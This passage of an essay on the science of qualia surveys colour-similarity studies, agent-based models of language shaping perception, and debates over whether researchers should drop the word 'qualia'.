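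Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did this with 93 colours in *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025), using an algorithm to search for the best match. They collected ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people. Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time. Between two groups with typical vision, the algorithm matched an average of 51 per cent of the colours exactly, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. The figure was 57 per cent between two colour-blind groups, but 3.8 per cent between a typical group and a colour-blind one, although a simple correlation would have made their patterns look fairly similar.

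Kawakita and colleagues regard a match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. Language models can produce a pattern of colour similarities that matches the human one, and Kawakita and colleagues do not conclude that the models see colours. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, also argues that a match is not sufficient, and adds that two people might share the whole pattern even if every colour looked different to each of them. Some structuralists would deny that this is possible. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, for example, defines the quality of red by its relations to other qualities, such as being more like orange than blue. If that is right, two people who share the pattern share the qualities, provided that they have experiences at all, which the pattern does not establish.

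Ratings are not entirely independent of learned words either. Kawakita and colleagues warn that people may draw on concepts as well as on how things look, so someone who calls two shades "blue" might rate them as more similar for that reason. *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children* (2025), by Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues, reduced this risk with a simple visual task for children and found no substantial differences in the pattern between children and adults or between Japan and China. Pooling answers is another limitation, since individuals within a group may differ. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers had people compare 58 colours three at a time and built a separate colour space for each participant.

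Researchers have also begun to match patterns in experience to patterns in the brain. In *Bridging subjective and neural state transitions in the rubber hand illusion*, they interviewed people about an illusion in which a fake hand comes to feel like one's own, and matched the stages people described to states in their brain waves. But they sorted the brain waves into as many states as there were stages in the interviews, so the way people described the experience determined how finely the researchers divided the brain activity.

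### Agents that invent names

Even a perfect map of similarities would not reveal whether language had helped to shape it. Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues (2024), in *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence*, propose to study this by building artificial agents. They think influence runs both ways, because people form a language out of what they perceive, and the language then affects how they perceive. Their basic model is a probability formula:

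$$p(w)\prod_k p(z_k \mid w)\,p(o_k \mid z_k)$$

Here *w* is the shared language, *z_k* is the internal state of agent *k*, and *o_k* is what that agent perceives. In the formula, shared words make some internal states more likely than others, and an agent's internal state predicts what it will perceive. Learning runs in the opposite direction: each agent forms internal states from its perceptions, and the group settles on words that fit everyone's states by playing naming games, in which agents attend to the same thing and converge on a name for it. In an earlier simulation of such a game, the shared names changed two agents' internal states so that they sorted things more alike.

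Taniguchi and colleagues suggest training models on different languages and comparing the patterns inside them with people's similarity ratings. This would avoid a problem with the colour experiments on people, because speakers of Greek and German differ in much more than their words for blue. Taniguchi and colleagues expect language to influence how people recognise objects and scenes more than the basic layout of what they see.

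Taniguchi and colleagues assume that patterns in internal states correspond to patterns in experience, though they admit that the real relation is probably complex and indirect. They do not aim to build a conscious machine. If a model developed a human-like pattern, this would show that its way of learning can produce the pattern and might do so in people. A constructivist could use such a model to explain how custom alters what experiences are like, but not to show that custom creates experience, because there is no reason to think that the agents feel anything.

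### What would count as success

If constructivists are right, the most informative measurements would compare people of different ages and communities as they learn. A successful theory would identify which practices enable a brain to feel, with evidence that a child who lacks them lacks the feeling as well as the words. Kurthen and colleagues suggested a different kind of success in 1998, in which new descriptions from neuroscience might change experience itself. On this view, a theory could become true partly because people came to accept it.

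Scientists could begin to test that idea by collecting people's similarity ratings for several pains, teaching them to describe the pains in terms of nerve activity, and collecting the ratings again later. If the pattern changed, that would be some evidence that descriptions affect more than vocabulary, though people might only have learned to judge their pains differently. Even a large change would not show that the feeling had begun to fade.

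For realists, success would be a measure that works for newborns and a theory of why it works. Chalmers hopes for simple laws that connect experiences with processes in the brain. Integrated information theorists instead start from experience and ask what a physical system would have to be like to match it. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) uses the example of reading a sentence, in which each word has its place on the page and earlier words linger as one reaches the last. The next step is to work out what causal relations could mirror these features. The method therefore depends on the initial description of the experience, which people write in words they have learned.

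On the middle view, scientists would need to look for measures of pain, much as realists do, and separately study why people find pain inexplicable. The second project would succeed if researchers could use people's religion, education or language to predict who finds pain inexplicable.

| If this view is right | Worth doing | Misguided | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructivism | Tracing how learning reorganises the brain and what people then feel | Treating adults in one culture as the standard; if culture constitutes experience, looking only inside single brains | Why custom, or a brain that custom has organised, comes with any feeling |
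| Realism | Finding measures that work without speech, in newborns, animals and unresponsive patients | Equating an ache with what the patient says or believes about it | Why the process that a measure detects feels like anything, if all scientists have is a correlation |
| The middle view | Measuring pain, and finding out who thinks it inexplicable and why | Searching the brain for a private item that nobody can describe | Why the tooth hurts |

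### Whether to drop the word

Some researchers think the science would go better without the word "qualia". Fitch, Allen and Roskies call qualia and zombies "a cautionary tale" about terms that bring in hidden assumptions. They argue that if a zombie could behave exactly like a person without feeling anything, feelings would make no difference to behaviour, and natural selection could not have favoured them. But if the painfulness of pain helps an animal learn to avoid the place where it was hurt, a creature without that feeling would not learn this and would behave differently. They recommend asking what consciousness enables animals to do, and expect its mystery to fade as the mystery of life did.

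They acknowledge that defenders of zombies could accuse them of begging the question. Chalmers can agree that feeling plays this role in real animals and still ask why a feeling is needed, when we can conceive of another process doing the same job. The comparison with life faces a similar reply, because people were mostly puzzled by how living things grow, reproduce and repair themselves, which are all functions. The proposal is still sensible as advice about research, because biologists can test which kinds of learning need awareness without first settling what is conceivable.

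In their editorial *The end of qualia*, Balconi, Cardella and colleagues (2026) give the concept more credit, saying it made scientists ask whether explaining access consciousness is enough. They object to its later use as proof that science can never explain experience. They also raise the possibility that qualia are a pseudoproblem created by the way Galileo, Descartes and Locke separated the mind from the world. In that case, scientists might abandon the question as they abandoned the search for the ether, the medium physicists once thought carried light.

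Not all ten papers support this. One keeps qualia but treats them as acts in which the brain questions its senses. Another uses detailed interviews to study how people respond to someone else's suffering, and so treats descriptions of experience as evidence that researchers can check and revise.

Much of the dispute is about how to define qualia. Manzotti and Perconti complain that no experiment could ever find a quale in the strict sense. This is a good reason to avoid the strict sense, but Kawakita and colleagues and Taniguchi and colleagues use "qualia" only to mean what experiences are like. Similar research can be done without the word. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* also matches relations between experiences to relations in the brain, but presents this as leaving qualia behind.

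The comparison with the ether implies more than a change of vocabulary. Physicists could drop the ether because they had a theory that accounted for the behaviour of light without it. Balconi and colleagues propose that scientists should instead explain how the world "becomes the world we experience", but anyone who did this would have to explain why there is experience at all. They write that nobody meets a quale "the way one runs into a rock, a color or a pain", so they count pain among the things people do meet.
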